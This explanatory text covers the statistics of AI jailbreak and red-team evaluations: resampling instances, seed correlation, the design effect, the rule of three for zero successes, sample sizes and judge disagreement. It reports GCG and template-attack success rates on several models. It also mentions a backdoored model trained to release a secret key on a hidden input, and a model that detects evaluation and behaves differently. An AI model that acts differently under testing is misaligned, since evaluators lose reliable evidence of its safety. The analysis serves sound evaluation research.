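The instance is the right unit to resample because the steps within a run are not independent. The best-so-far loss at step 51 is usually the same as, or close to, the loss at step 50. Five runs of 100 steps produce 500 losses, but treating them as 500 independent observations would make the interval about ten times too narrow, since √(500/5) = 10. The procedure also keeps seeds on the same prompt together, because extra seeds are not new instances. It doesn't need to resample the seeds separately, because the differences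 between instances already include some variation from seeds, which a second round of resampling would count twice.

The bootstrap can't create instances that the sample lacks, so it can't make up for a small test. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals, like the textbook ones, were too narrow on small samples. The bootstrap is particularly bad at estimating extremes. A's highest final loss is 4.0, and about two-thirds of the resamples have the same maximum, while none can have a higher one.

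A 95% band around a curve applies to one step at a time. If evaluators search two curves for the step with the biggest gap, they will find a significant difference more than 5% of the time even when the models are equally robust. They should choose the step budget for the comparison before looking at the curves.

### Ten seeds on the same 200 requests

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how the robustness of Tulu 3 changed during training. Under GCG, its ASR was 0.52 ± 0.03 after DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and 0.54 ± 0.01 after the next stage, RLVR, which rewards answers that a program can check. Each figure is the average of ten seeds on the same 200 requests, and the margins are 95% intervals based on the variation between seeds.

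The ± 0.01 therefore describes how much the average might change if the researchers ran ten more seeds on the same requests. The paper mentions a bootstrap over requests, but the printed margin is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of requests. The margin for new requests would be about 0.02 even if all 2,000 runs were independent, and ten runs on one request are not independent.

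The margin is widest if each request either always succeeds or always fails. The ten seeds then add no information, and the margin is

1.96 × √( 0.54 × 0.46 / 200 ) ≈ 0.07

The true margin is probably close to this. An interval of ± 0.01 over ten seeds implies that the ASR had a standard deviation of about 0.014 across seeds. The standard deviation would be 0.035 if every request had the same 54% chance of success on each run and the runs were independent. The lower figure suggests that most requests nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Differences between requests then account for roughly 85% of the variance, and the margin for new requests is between 0.06 and 0.07.

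The 2-point gap between the two versions of Tulu 3 is far too small to generalise from, and both had an ASR of 58% on JailbreakBench, a second benchmark of 100 requests. Under the template attack, however, the ASR rose from 67% after DPO to 90% after RLVR. This 23-point gap is well outside the margin of about 8 points for new requests, and the ASR also rose on JailbreakBench, from 73% to 88%.

The reported differences between Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version could also mislead. Under the templates, the original model's ASR was three points higher on the first benchmark but one point lower on JailbreakBench.

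### Requests that share a source

New prompts can also be less independent than they look, because benchmarks often contain many variations on one template or topic. A model that resists one variation will probably resist the others.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school mathematics problems. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variations each, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider in the second case, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

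Survey statisticians describe this loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. The formula also applies to repeated seeds. With ten seeds per request and a ρ of about 0.85, the design effect is 8.65, so the 2,000 runs on Tulu 3 give about as much information as 230 independent runs.

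The usual remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single prompts, but this is unreliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's tests, the resulting intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% with ten. On a coding benchmark with tasks from only two software projects, they contained it 53% of the time. Qiu got much better results by estimating ρ from earlier evaluations and widening the ordinary interval to match. An evaluator without such data should take requests from as many sources as possible.

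### When no attack succeeds

If an attack fails on every instance, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on its success rate. When each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no successes on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.57%. The approximation is poor for very small samples. With no successes on five prompts, it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

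The bound applies only to the attack that the evaluator ran, on prompts like those in the test. Kim and colleagues' retrained models resisted some attack texts, and the rule of three would have given a valid upper bound for those texts. That bound would not have covered the new GCG searches that then broke two of the models.

The bound also assumes that the judge detects every successful attack. If it detects only 76% of them, zero recorded successes on 520 prompts gives an upper bound of about 0.75% instead of 0.57%.

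Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose the true harm rate is either p or half of p. The result is less likely at the higher rate, by a factor of

Λ = ( (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) )ⁿ

The smaller Λ is, the stronger the evidence for the lower rate. With 520 prompts and a p of 1%, Λ is 0.07, so seeing no harmful responses is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the result is almost no evidence for the lower rate. Rearranging the formula gives the number of prompts an evaluator needs.

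| Harm rate p | Prompts for a chance below 5% of seeing no harm | Prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards p/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

Kaur compared these requirements with eight evaluation suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Most were big enough to give useful evidence about harms that occur 1% of the time, but none was big enough for harms that occur 0.1% of the time. Comparing models is harder. The suites had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting a difference between models with harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, and a good chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. These figures depend on assumed harm rates, and one suite tests whether models refuse harmless requests, so the audit is better evidence about sample sizes than about individual benchmarks.

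Reporting is also poor. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Anthropic, in its report on Claude 2, flagged four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

### Gaps that more data cannot close

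Testing more prompts narrows the interval around a robustness score but does not remove systematic errors from the test setup or the judge. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and was 47% without a system prompt. They also applied two common judges to more than five million responses, and the ASRs measured by the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

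A larger total can also hide a mistake in how trials were counted. Kaur points out that an expert who tries 100 prompts on a model, choosing each based on the last response, has run one trial, not 100. The same applies to GCG, where each step starts from the previous text. A failed run of 500 steps is one failure, so putting n = 500 into the rule of three would give a meaningless bound.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of safety when the attack succeeds much more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. Let q₁ be its chance of success if the model is unsafe and q₀ its chance if the model is acceptably safe. A failure is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) times as likely on an unsafe model as on a safe one. In Kaur's illustration, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so a single failure gives a ratio of 1/9. This is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark when p is 0.1%. An attack that succeeds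 90% of the time on both kinds of model gives no evidence of whether a model is safe.

To estimate q₁, the evaluator has to run the attack on a model known to be vulnerable. Schwinn and colleagues proposed training a model to release a secret key on a hidden input, and such a model could be used here. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. The estimates also may not apply to the model under test if it detects the evaluation and behaves differently.

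Finally, the test prompts may not resemble the ones that matter. Kaur compared two jailbreak benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.06 to the real messages. However, most of those messages came from ordinary users, and a jailbreak benchmark is supposed to resemble attacks. Checking whether it does would require a large public collection of real attack prompts, and Kaur knows of none.
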